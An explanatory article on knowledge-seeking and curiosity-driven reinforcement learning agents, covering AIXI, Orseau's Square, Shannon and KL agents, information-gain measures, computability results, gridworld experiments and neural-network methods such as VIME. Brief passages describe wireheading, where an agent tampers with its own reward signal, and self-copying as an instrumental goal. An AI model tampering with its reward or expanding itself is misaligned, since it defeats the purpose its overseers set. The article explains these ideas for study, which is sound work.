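# Knowledge-seeking and curiosity-driven agents: self-deception, survival, resources and control

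## What does it mean to reward an agent for learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number that, in most applications, marks success at a task people have set, such as winning a chess game or steering a robot to a target. Since about 1990, researchers have also designed agents whose reward comes from learning itself. Such an agent receives reward when an observation surprises it, improves its forecasts or changes its beliefs about how its world works, and it may have no outside task.

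These agents fall into two families. A knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power that uses the rules of probability to reason from its evidence, and aims only to learn as much as possible about its environment. A curiosity-driven agent is a practical program, now usually a neural network, that trains on an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own predictions or learning. Both are of interest for more than faster training. Laurent Orseau, the computer scientist who defined the first ideal agent of this sort, told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge. It is harder to say whether that is true, and whether an agent that aims only to learn would still have reasons to survive, gather resources and control its surroundings. Answering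 these questions requires some definitions first.

### The agent, its environment and value

A robot stands in front of two levers. At each step it pulls one, and a lamp lights up either green, which brings a reward of 1, or red, which brings 0. The robot is the agent, and everything it interacts with, including the levers and lamp, is the environment. A pull is an action and the colour of the lamp is an observation. The history is the record of all pulls and colours so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define policies over whole histories because an agent may see only part of its world. If a hidden counter turned the lamp red on every tenth pull, the robot could not detect this from the latest colour alone, but it might from the full history.

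The horizon is how far into the future the agent counts rewards. It can be a fixed number of steps, but more often designers give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a factor such as 0.9 for each step of delay. With this factor, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now. Less than 5 percent of the total weight lies beyond the 29th step, so a planner that ignores everything later loses little.

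Value is the total reward that the agent expects between now and its horizon. It has a recursive form, the Bellman equation: the value of a situation is the reward expected from the next step plus the value of the situation that follows. For an agent that always takes the best action, and leaving the fading factor aside,

V(h) = max over a of Σₑ p(e | h, a) · [r(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where h is the history, a an action, e what the agent then perceives, r(e) the reward that comes with it and p its probability. The agent starts at the last step and works backwards.

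Suppose the robot knows that the left lever gives green 60 percent of the time. The right lever is either good, with green on every pull, or a dud, with red on every pull, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. With one pull to go, left has a value of 0.6 and right a value of 0.5, so the robot pulls left. With two pulls to go, it pulls right first. Pulling left twice is worth 1.2 on average. Pulling right first is worth 0.5 on average, and it shows the robot whether the right lever is good. After green, the robot pulls right again for a certain 1, and after red it pulls left for an average of 0.6. The second pull is therefore worth 0.8 on average, and the whole plan is worth 1.3.

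### Belief, the mixture and AIXI

The robot's doubt about the right lever is a small case of Bayesian belief. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of them a complete account of a possible environment that gives a probability to every observation after every history and action. Each hypothesis ν carries a weight w, which is the agent's current degree of belief in it. The agent's overall forecast, the Bayesian mixture, is the weighted average of all their forecasts:

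ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

After each observation e, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), where ν(e) is the probability of e under that hypothesis and ξ(e) is its probability under the mixture. Before the first pull of the right lever, the probability of green under the mixture is 0.5. If green comes, the weight of "good" rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, and the weight of "dud" drops to 0.

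Aslanides and colleagues point out that a mixture forecast combines two kinds of uncertainty. The 50 percent for the right lever comes from ignorance, which one pull removes. The 60 percent for the left lever comes from noise in the environment, so the outcome will be no easier to predict however many times the agent pulls it. Both appear in the mixture as probabilities, and an agent that uses only the mixture cannot tell them apart.

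A general-purpose agent needs a much longer list of hypotheses than "good" and "dud". In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic probability, proposed including every environment that a computer program could generate and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. In the Solomonoff prior, a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits reduce it to 1/1024. "The right lever always gives green" takes a shorter program than "The right lever gives green except on pulls 17, 40 and 212", so it starts with more weight. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces the scheme to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

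Marcus Hutter's AIXI combines this prior with the planning rule above. At each step it considers every program that fits its history, and it alternates between maximising over its own future actions and averaging over future observations, up to the end of its life. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm because it is only "limit-computable", which means that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but nothing would indicate when they had settled.

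AIXI is also flawed as an ideal. Badly chosen starting weights can ruin its performance, and Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, that is, guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment it considers possible. The levers show how a sensible planner can explore too little. Suppose the robot gives the right lever only a 10 percent chance of being good and looks 13 steps ahead at every step. By the calculation above, the expected loss from trying the right lever is slightly larger than the expected gain (trying it would be worthwhile from a horizon of 14). So the robot pulls left, learns nothing about the right lever, and repeats the same choice forever. Aslanides makes the general point in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to these agents, that AIXI learns to estimate correctly how well its own policy does, which is a weaker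 property than finding the best policy.

### Entropy and divergence

To reward learning, a designer has to measure it, and it can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory. Entropy is the number of bits of uncertainty in a forecast. It is the average of −log₂ p over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits.

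The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For new beliefs q and old beliefs p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q · log₂(q/p)

Someone takes a coin from a drawer that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and starts out believing that each is equally likely. If a toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the new belief diverges from the old by 1 bit. If it lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises only to two thirds, a divergence of 0.08 bits. Information gain is this divergence of the new belief from the old. If the person knows from the start that the coin is fair, each toss still has 1 bit of entropy but gives no information gain, because the result can't change what they believe about the coin. Some designs reward an agent for entropy and others for information gain. The direction of the divergence also matters, because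 the divergence of the new belief from the old generally differs from that of the old from the new.

### Three things that go by the name of curiosity

An agent may explore because the knowledge will help it get something else. Economists and decision theorists call the worth of such knowledge the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding with the information minus the expected result of deciding without it. Suppose the robot has one pull left, the right lever still has its original even odds of being good, and a technician offers to open the casing and show whether it is. Without the look, the robot's best choice is the left lever, worth 0.6. With the look, it chooses right half the time, for 1, and left half the time, for 0.6, which averages 0.8. The look is therefore worth 0.2, and the robot should give up no more than that much expected reward for it. If the left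 lever gave green every time, the look would be worth nothing, since no answer could change the choice. Knowledge is an instrumental goal here, meaning that the agent seeks it because it helps with a further aim. Hutter gives two other instrumental goals for a pure reward maximiser, self-improvement and making copies of itself, though AIXI would make copies only if it believed they would serve its goals.

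Practical agents can rarely work out the value of information as an ideal planner would, so their designers often give them a bonus for exploring. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, writes the total reward as a function of an external part and an internal part, in the simplest case their sum. A robot that looks only one step ahead would pull the left lever, which is worth 0.6 to the right lever's 0.5. A bonus of 0.2 for a lever it has never tried raises the right lever to 0.7, so the robot pulls that one instead. As the lever becomes familiar, the bonus shrinks and the external reward again determines the robot's choice. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recommends such bonuses above all for tasks where external rewards are rare or missing, because an agent that never meets a reward by chance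 has nothing to learn from.

For a knowledge-seeking agent, learning is the final aim. A robot of this type would pull the right lever for the one bit of information it yields, and would not care whether the lamp turned green or red. After that pull it would have nothing more to learn from either lever, and if it could leave the room, it would look elsewhere. All three robots may well begin with the right lever, so their first move does not show which type each one is. The robot that wants green lamps stops investigating once further knowledge would not improve its choices, and the one with the bonus stops when the bonus has faded. The knowledge-seeker continues for as long as it expects to learn anything. Arguments about what a "curious" machine would do in the long run apply to the knowledge-seeker, but not automatically to a game-playing program with an exploration bonus.

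The learning procedure can be the same in all of them. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, takes up the psychologists' contrast between doing something for an external prize and doing it for its own sake, and observes that a reinforcement learner processes both kinds of reward signal in the same way. He adds that the agent in the textbook diagram is only the part of a robot that learns from reward. The part that computes the reward counts as environment, even when it is inside the robot.

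The reward signal is therefore the output of a device that a capable agent might reach. Wireheading means raising one's own reward or utility signal by tampering with it instead of doing what it was meant to reward. The lever-pulling robot would be wireheading if it painted its camera lens green. The word recalls experiments, published by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains.

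### From curious controllers to an agent without a teacher

Jürgen Schmidhuber began the practical line of work at the Technical University of Munich. In Schmidhuber (1991), *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, one network, the world model, learns to predict what the agent will perceive next, and a second, the controller, chooses the actions. The controller receives reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so it steers towards situations that the model predicts badly. As the model improves on them, the reward stops and the controller moves on, which Schmidhuber compared to boredom.

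The scheme assumes that a large error means there is something to learn. But randomness can also cause large errors, and the controller then keeps returning to whatever is unpredictable. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) added a module that learns how reliable the model's predictions are, and rewarded the controller for changes in that reliability. A source of noise stays equally unreliable however long the agent watches it, so it soon yields no reward. In a small artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Later experiments, which Schmidhuber reviewed in 2005, also found that a curiosity reward can help agents collect outside reward faster. By then, some groups were rewarding their agents for prediction errors and others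 for improvement in prediction, and both approaches continued in the neural-network agents of the following decade.

The theoretical work starts from an objection to AIXI. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, argued that AIXI cannot count as fully autonomous because it depends on rewards that some "teacher" must provide to define its tasks. In the journal version, Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, added that AIXI is arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent for this reason. His alternative keeps AIXI's Bayesian approach but drops the teacher's rewards. He placed it halfway between Solomonoff's method, which only predicts, and AIXI, which acts for reward. The new agent acts to explore its world completely.

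Making knowledge the goal also removes the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A reward-seeking agent has to divide its time between using what it knows and looking for something better. Orseau told Muehlhauser that for a knowledge-seeking agent, exploration is exploitation. He could prove that, with certain kinds of horizon, this agent is asymptotically optimal, unlike AIXI.

How much independence the agent gains is debatable, because its designer still chooses the list of hypotheses and their starting weights. Hutter had also noted that a robot controlled by AIXI would start out knowing almost nothing about our world and, without a teacher to guide it, would drain its battery. A knowledge-seeking robot would start out just as ignorant, so although Orseau's definition removes the need for a teacher to give rewards, a newly built robot might still need one to keep it from harm.

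A more technical limit of the 2011 agent is that it works as intended only in deterministic worlds, where the same history and action always lead to the same observation. Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser that in other worlds it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) addresses this problem with a second agent, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure what it learns and does not treat noise as information.

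## How do ideal knowledge-seeking agents measure what they learn?

A knowledge-seeking agent plans like AIXI and holds the same kind of belief, a weighted list of hypotheses about its environment. As Aslanides and colleagues point out, it differs only in its utility, the number that replaces reward. Orseau and his co-authors proposed three utilities. Two reward the agent for observations it considered improbable, and one rewards it for changing its beliefs.

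### Three utilities

Orseau introduced the first two agents in 2011. Both start from ξ(h), the probability that the Bayesian mixture assigned in advance to the whole history h of observations, given the actions that the agent took:

Square agent: u(h) = −ξ(h)

Shannon agent: u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

Both agents receive more utility for histories they considered less likely. Suppose the mixture assigned a probability of 1/2 to each of the last three lamp colours. The history then has a probability of 1/8, which is worth −0.125 to the Square agent and 3 bits to the Shannon agent. A fourth such observation raises these to −0.0625 and 4 bits. The Square agent's utility cannot exceed 0, so each further surprise adds less than the one before. The Shannon agent gains one bit from every such observation because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. Its utility has no upper limit, and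 an observation with a probability of one in a million is worth about 20 bits.

The Square and Shannon agents are named after the quantities they maximise on average. When planning, each agent weights the utility of every possible observation by that observation's probability. The Square agent thus maximises −Σ ξ(e)², a negative sum of squares, and the Shannon agent maximises −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e), the Shannon entropy of its forecast. Both quantities are highest when the forecast spreads evenly over many outcomes. Both agents are therefore entropy-seeking, meaning that they seek observations they consider improbable, whether or not they learn anything from them.

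In a deterministic world, the Shannon agent does learn from improbable observations. Every hypothesis predicts exactly one observation after each action, so whatever the agent observes eliminates all the hypotheses that predicted something else. The remaining hypotheses all gave the observation a probability of 1, so its probability under the mixture is their total weight before the observation. If they hold 1/8 of the weight, the agent discards the other 7/8 and multiplies the weight of each remaining hypothesis by eight. The divergence of the new belief from the old is then log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The agent's utility is −log₂ of 1/8, which is also 3 bits. The same reasoning applies to every observation, so the agent's utility always equals its information gain. When only one hypothesis is left, nothing surprises the agent any more and its utility stops growing.

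A coin that the agent knows to be fair breaks this equality, because each toss earns the Shannon agent one bit and teaches it nothing. Orseau et al. therefore based their 2013 agent on the beliefs themselves. The KL agent, short for Kullback-Leibler, receives the information gain:

KL agent: u(e) = Σ w(ν | e) · log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)]

where w(ν) is the weight of hypothesis ν before the observation e, and w(ν | e) its weight afterwards. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which sets several intrinsic rewards side by side in one notation, credits the idea to a 1995 paper by Storck and colleagues as well as to Orseau's group. The direction of the divergence matters here. If the agent measured the divergence of its old belief from its new one, any observation that ruled out a hypothesis completely would be worth an infinite amount, because the formula would divide by a weight of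 zero.

### Separating noise from information

A few lines of algebra show how the Shannon agent's aim relates to the KL agent's. Let H(ξ) be the entropy of the mixture's forecast of the next observation, and H(ν) the entropy of the forecast that hypothesis ν makes on its own. By definition,

H(ξ) = −Σₑ ξ(e) · log₂ ξ(e)

The mixture is the weighted average of the hypotheses, so the first ξ(e) can be written as Σ w(ν) · ν(e):

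H(ξ) = −Σ_ν w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) · log₂ ξ(e)

The next step rewrites log₂ ξ(e) as log₂ ν(e) − log₂ [ν(e)/ξ(e)], which splits the sum in two:

H(ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · H(ν) + Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

The first part is the expected noise, the randomness that would remain in the forecast if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The second part measures how much the hypotheses disagree about what will happen next. If they all make the same forecast, each matches the mixture, so this part is zero.

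The disagreement between hypotheses is also the expected information gain. The rule for updating beliefs sets w(ν | e) equal to w(ν) · ν(e)/ξ(e). It follows that ν(e)/ξ(e) equals w(ν | e)/w(ν), and that w(ν) · ν(e) equals ξ(e) · w(ν | e). With both substitutions, the second part becomes

Σₑ ξ(e) · Σ_ν w(ν | e) · log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)]

which is the KL agent's utility, averaged over everything it might observe. So the entropy of the forecast is the sum of the expected noise and the expected information gain. The Shannon agent maximises the whole sum and the KL agent only the gain. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* writes this gain as the mutual information between the agent's future observations and the environment. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so an observation reveals as much about the environment, on average, as knowledge of the environment would reveal about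 the observation.

For example, a robot faces a machine with three levers and has two equally likely hypotheses about how it works. Each pull makes a display show 1 or 0. Lever A always gives 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, so one pull reveals which is true. Lever B gives 1 or 0 with equal probability under both. Lever C gives 1 with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. The mixture of the two hypotheses assigns 1 and 0 equal probability for every lever, but the levers differ in how much the robot can learn from a pull about which hypothesis is true.

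| Lever | Forecast entropy (bits) | Expected noise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

With one pull left, the Shannon agent values every lever at 1 bit and the Square agent values each at −0.5. Neither agent therefore prefers A, but the KL agent pulls it.

More pulls do not help the entropy-seeking agents. A display with two possible outcomes has at most 1 bit of entropy per pull, so a Shannon agent that pulls B a thousand times collects a thousand bits, the most any policy could collect. It still never finds out which hypothesis is true. If it pulled A first, A would have no entropy left, C would have 0.469 bits, and B would still have 1 bit, so the agent would go to B and stay there. If a fourth lever showed one of eight colours at random under both hypotheses, its forecast would have 3 bits of entropy,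 and both the Shannon and the Square agent would prefer it to A from the start. The KL agent would value it at zero. Neural-network agents rewarded for prediction errors have a similar weakness.

Noise can still slow the KL agent down when it is mixed with information. If A and B were out of order, the robot would have to use C. Its first pull would gain 0.531 bits on average, its second 0.211 and its third 0.120. The average gains shrink because the robot is usually closer to certainty each time, and their total approaches 1 bit without exceeding it.

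The gain from a single pull can be far from the average. Suppose the first pull of C shows 1, so that the robot gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9, and the second pull shows 0, which returns it to even odds. The second pull has moved its belief by 0.737 bits, although the robot now knows no more about the machine than when it started. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and Aslanides and colleagues instead define information gain as the entropy of the belief before the observation minus its entropy afterwards. By that definition, the second pull's gain is −0.531 bits, because the robot has become less certain. The two definitions give the same number when the agent averages over what it might observe, so an agent that plans perfectly makes the same choices under either of them. But when an observation overturns a confident belief, the gain is large if measured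 by the divergence and negative if measured by the drop in entropy.

### What the theorems guarantee

Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that Orseau and his co-authors proved that both the Shannon agent and the KL agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. "Strongly" means that, with probability 1, the agent's shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero. The weak version requires only the average shortfall over time to shrink to zero, so it allows occasional lapses.

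The proof for the first agent covers only a class of horizon functions, not every way of discounting the future. The true environment must be among the agent's hypotheses, which is much easier to assume when they include every computable environment than when a designer writes a short list. The theorem holds in the limit and gives no bound on how long convergence takes. Value here means the agent's own utility, so the theorem doesn't show how well the agent would do at an outside task. It also compares policies only from the agent's present situation onwards, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there.

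Orseau et al. also proved that the KL agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI may never learn these consequences, like the robot that stuck to the left lever forever. They defined the KL agent for any countable list of hypotheses and any starting weights, and concentrated on the list of all computable stochastic environments. Their result therefore extends beyond the deterministic worlds to which the Shannon agent's guarantee applies.

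A small example shows why a drive to learn leads to this kind of knowledge. Suppose an agent starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses and, for simplicity, finishes each plan before it makes the next. It can expect to gain at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, over its lifetime. Whenever it expects to gain at least 0.01 bits from some plan, it carries out such a plan, so this can happen at most about 660 times on average. After the last time, it expects to gain less than 0.01 bits from any available plan, including those it has never tried. This is possible only if the hypotheses that still have substantial weight give nearly the same forecast of each plan's results, so the agent can predict what the untried plans would lead to.

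An agent can correctly predict everything within its planning horizon without knowing its environment completely. One hypothesis might be that the right lever always gives green, and another that it gives green until the millionth pull and then red forever. An agent that plans a thousand steps ahead cannot gain anything by telling these two apart until it gets close to the millionth pull, so its belief can remain divided between them for a very long time.

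Orseau et al. also showed that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. If the agent knows that it will see the same blank screen forever after some action, every later forecast has zero entropy, so the decomposition gives zero information gain. The agent therefore prefers any alternative that still offers something to learn. The Shannon agent would also avoid the blank screen, but it would be attracted to a trap full of random static, which the KL agent would value at zero, just like the blank screen. This reasoning depends on what the agent already believes about the action, so it does not establish how the agent treats a danger it has not yet recognised.

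### How much is there to learn?

The 6.6 bits is an example of a general limit. If the utility of each observation is the drop in entropy it causes, the intermediate terms cancel in the sum, and the agent's total utility is the entropy of its starting belief minus the entropy of its present one. Entropy is never negative, so the total can't exceed the entropy of the starting belief. The same limit holds for the divergence measure, but only on average. In the example with lever C, the robot's belief moved by 0.531 bits and then by 0.737 bits, a total of 1.27 bits, although the entropy of its starting belief was only 1 bit.

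Aslanides and colleagues used the limit in their planning program, which requires a range of possible utility values. For the KL agent, they set the range from zero to the entropy of the prior. The lower end is not exact, since the drop in entropy can be negative, as it was on the second pull of C. For the Square agent, the range is −1 to 0. The Shannon agent's utility has no upper limit, so they had to choose one arbitrarily.

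With a Solomonoff-type prior, the limit disappears. A hypothesis with a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ and contributes ℓ · 2^−ℓ bits to the entropy, so the entropy is roughly the average program length, which is infinite. We can show this by comparing the prior with a simpler one that numbers the hypotheses 2, 3, 4 and so on, and gives the nth a weight proportional to 1/(n · (log₂ n)²). These weights have a finite sum, but their contributions to the entropy shrink only about as fast as 1/(n · log₂ n), which has an infinite sum. Because a short program can compute these weights, the Solomonoff prior gives each hypothesis at least a fixed fraction of its weight in the simpler prior. For small weights, a larger weight contributes more to the entropy, so the Solomonoff prior's entropy must be infinite too.

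No single observation is infinitely valuable, because its expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of the forecast. A lamp with eight colours yields on average at most 3 bits per observation, or 300 bits in a hundred observations. A finite horizon, or a factor that gives later gains less weight, therefore keeps the agent's value finite. Leike and Hutter give their agents a finite lifetime. Without either, the agent could face two plans with infinite expected information gain and have no basis for choosing between them.

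The amount to learn in any particular world is finite. The mixture always includes the true environment μ with its starting weight w(μ), so the probability it gives to any history is at least w(μ) · μ(h). The ratio of the true probability to the mixture's probability is therefore at most 1/w(μ). The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the histories that μ produces, is the sum of all the divergences between the true forecast and the agent's forecast. For a world whose shortest program has 500 bits, that sum is at most 500 bits, however long the agent watches. The infinity appears only because an agent that doesn't yet know which world it is in has to average these limits over all the possible worlds, and that average is infinite.

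A designer who wants a finite budget can use a prior that falls more steeply, for instance one that divides the weight by four instead of two for each extra bit of program. The entropy is then finite, but the agent starts with a stronger bias towards simple worlds. The limit for the 500-bit world rises to about 1,000 bits, because the agent needs more evidence before it gives that world substantial probability.

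### What a machine could compute

No computer can run these agents or AIXI exactly. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal model is useless unless an ordinary computer can at least approximate it. They take limit-computability as the minimum, meaning that some program's outputs must eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when.

Leike and Hutter proved that the Shannon and KL agents meet this standard if their policies need only come within any chosen margin ε of the best value. Exactly optimal policies may be harder to compute. The best bound Leike and Hutter proved for them is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. At that level, a machine would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop, and even then it might reach the answer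 only in the limit.

The difference arises because a program can estimate the value of each action ever more precisely, but if two actions have exactly the same value, its estimates may forever alternate over which is better. A margin of ε solves the problem because the program can stick with either action once both are close enough to the best. Both results assume a finite lifetime that a program can compute. Leike and Hutter had earlier shown that AIXI is limit-computable under the same allowance for near-optimal policies, so by this measure, seeking knowledge instead of reward does not make the ideal harder to approximate. They left open whether exactly optimal knowledge-seeking belongs to the lower level, but expected that it does not.

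Their paper also gives an example of an entropy-seeking agent failing in a world without ordinary noise. The list of all programs includes some that produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. For such a program, the probabilities of the possible next observations sum to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the world ends. A designer can leave the forecast as it is or normalise it by scaling the probabilities up to sum to 1.

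Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses, two actions and one step to plan for. After action α, the first hypothesis gives observation 0 with probability 0.1, the second gives observation 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise the world ends. After action β, both hypotheses give 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise the world ends. Only α can show which hypothesis is true. In the unnormalised mixture, α leads to each of the two observations with probability 0.05, for a total entropy of 0.432 bits, and β leads to 0 with probability 0.5, for an entropy of 0.5 bits. The Shannon agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing about which hypothesis is true.

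According to Leike and Hutter, the agent mistakes entropy from the possible end of the world for knowledge. With normalised forecasts, α is worth 1 bit and β nothing, so the agent chooses α. Leike and Hutter add that the normalised prior predicts just as well. But in this example, normalising also leads the agent to choose the action with a 90 percent chance of ending its world over the one with a 50 percent chance, because scaling the probabilities up removes that risk from its calculation.

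### The agents in a gridworld

Aslanides and colleagues implemented all three agents in AIXIjs, which runs in a web browser. The agent moves through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, starting in the top left corner. At each step it moves one tile or stands still, and it sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward on 75 percent of the steps the agent spends there and looks like an empty tile the rest of the time. A knowledge-seeking agent treats the reward as just another observation. Because calculating over all possible futures would take too long, the program samples 600 of them before each move and looks six steps ahead. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and recorded what share of the reachable tiles it had visited.

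In the "Hooked on Noise" demonstration, Aslanides put a noisy tile beside the starting point. The tile drew random observations from a set so large that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the tile. The KL agent ignored it and explored the maze normally. Aslanides designed this world to defeat the entropy-seeking agents, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often such a trap would occur by accident.

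The ordinary maze is a fairer test because the dispenser is its only source of randomness. Aslanides ran it with two kinds of prior knowledge. In one version the agent knew the map and was uncertain only about which of the 100 tiles held the dispenser. In the other it had to learn what was on every tile separately. The table shows the average percentage of tiles visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

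| Agent | Uncertain only about the dispenser | Uncertain about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The KL agent's lead in the first version is weak evidence of how well it learns. Finding the dispenser removes all 6.6 bits of an agent's uncertainty. The Square and Shannon agents then stay on the dispenser because its irregular rewards, with 0.81 bits of entropy per step, are the only thing they still can't predict. For the KL agent, every action is now worth zero, and the program breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders and happens to visit more tiles. The standard deviations are large because deliberate exploration ends when an agent finds the dispenser, which happens earlier in some runs than in others.

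In the second version, finding the dispenser leaves the KL agent as uncertain about the other tiles as before, so it keeps exploring. It had visited more than 90 percent of the maze after 100 steps. In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it found the dispenser by step 36 and left it for unexplored parts of the maze. At step 440 it was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit made it slightly more certain that the tile was empty. The difference between the two columns comes entirely from the designer's list of hypotheses. An agent with a short list runs out of things to learn, even if most of the maze is still unvisited.

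Two features of the program keep the second column from being a clean comparison of the three definitions. Aslanides gave the KL agent a simpler measure, based on how likely each tile was to hold the dispenser, because exact information gain would have taken too long to compute for so many connected tiles. The Shannon agent's low score is also probably due in part to the planner. The more often an agent visits an empty tile, the less likely it considers a reward there, and the more bits of utility the Shannon agent would get from one. An exact planner would find that the falling probability outweighs the rising utility. A planner that has to guess the upper limit of utility can misjudge this balance and make the agent pursue events that almost never happen. The Square agent's utility has fixed limits, so it doesn't have this problem, and it explored 14 percentage points more of the maze than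 the Shannon agent.

Aslanides found that in the first version of the maze, both entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than the AIXI-type agent that was trying to maximise it. This is partly a coincidence of the design, because the only source of noise is also the only source of reward. But a reward-maximising agent with the same hypotheses and prior should do at least as well as any other, and more than tripling its number of sampled futures, to 2,000, made little difference. Aslanides considered a programming error and a quirk of the planner, found neither explanation convincing, and left the question open. Since all the agents share that planner, the finer differences in the table may partly reflect how it works.

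## How are curious agents built with neural networks, and what do they do?

The KL agent needs a list of hypotheses and a weight for each one, which is manageable for a maze of 100 tiles but not for a robot. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) calculate in *VIME* that a table for a simulated walking robot described by 26 numbers, each rounded to one of ten levels, would need 10²⁶ entries. Practical agents therefore use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. They also replace exact information gain with a quantity that is easier to compute.

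Nearly all curious agents built with neural networks run the same loop. A policy network chooses an action a in state s, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The program computes an intrinsic reward from this transition, usually with the help of a second network that makes predictions. After a batch of steps, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The second network trains on the same data, so similar transitions produce smaller rewards next time. The designs differ mainly in how they compute the reward.

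### Approximating information gain

VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, stays closest to the KL agent. A network predicts the next state, and each possible setting θ of its weights counts as one hypothesis about how the environment works. The ideal reward would be the divergence of the new belief about θ from the old one. To compute it exactly, a program would have to average over every possible setting of the weights, which is generally intractable for a neural network. Houthooft and colleagues instead describe the belief about each weight by a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and treat the weights as independent. The total reward is

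r′ = r + η · KL( q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ) )

where r is the outside reward, q is the approximate belief, φ is the list of means and spreads before the transition, φ′ is the same list afterwards, and η sets the size of the bonus. If a transition moves the mean of one weight by 0.1 while its spread stays at 0.5, that weight contributes about 0.03 bits. The same move in a weight with a spread of 0.1 contributes 25 times as much, because the agent had been surer of it.

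The program obtains φ′ by taking a single optimisation step on the latest transition, and uses φ′ only to compute the reward. It trains the model at regular intervals on random samples of stored transitions. The direction of the divergence, which matters for an ideal agent, made no significant difference in the experiments. Houthooft and colleagues explain that the two directions give nearly the same value when each update is small.

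The approximation is rough in two ways. Independent bell curves cannot represent a belief that two weights must change together. The program also divides each divergence by the median of recent ones, so the reward for a typical transition is about 1 however few bits the agent is still learning. The limit on the KL agent's total expected gain therefore does not apply to VIME's rescaled reward. Houthooft and colleagues reply that once the model has learned everything, all transitions produce almost the same divergence, so the bonus no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer any of them.

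VIME's bonus supplemented the outside reward, but at first the bonus was the only reward the agent received. In one task the outside reward came only when a car escaped from a valley, and in another only when a simulated cheetah had run five units forward. VIME reached these goals in most cases, while agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never did. Agents given a plain prediction-error bonus also did badly.

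A cheaper way to approximate information gain is to train several networks and see where they disagree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models to predict the next state. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random selection of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over the models of ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

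where f_k is the prediction of model k and f̄ the average prediction. The ensemble is a crude version of the disagreement between hypotheses that the KL agent maximises, with five equally weighted models in place of all computable hypotheses. If the models predict a fair coin coded as 0 or 1, they all converge on 0.5 and the reward falls to zero, whereas the squared error of each prediction stays at 0.25 forever.

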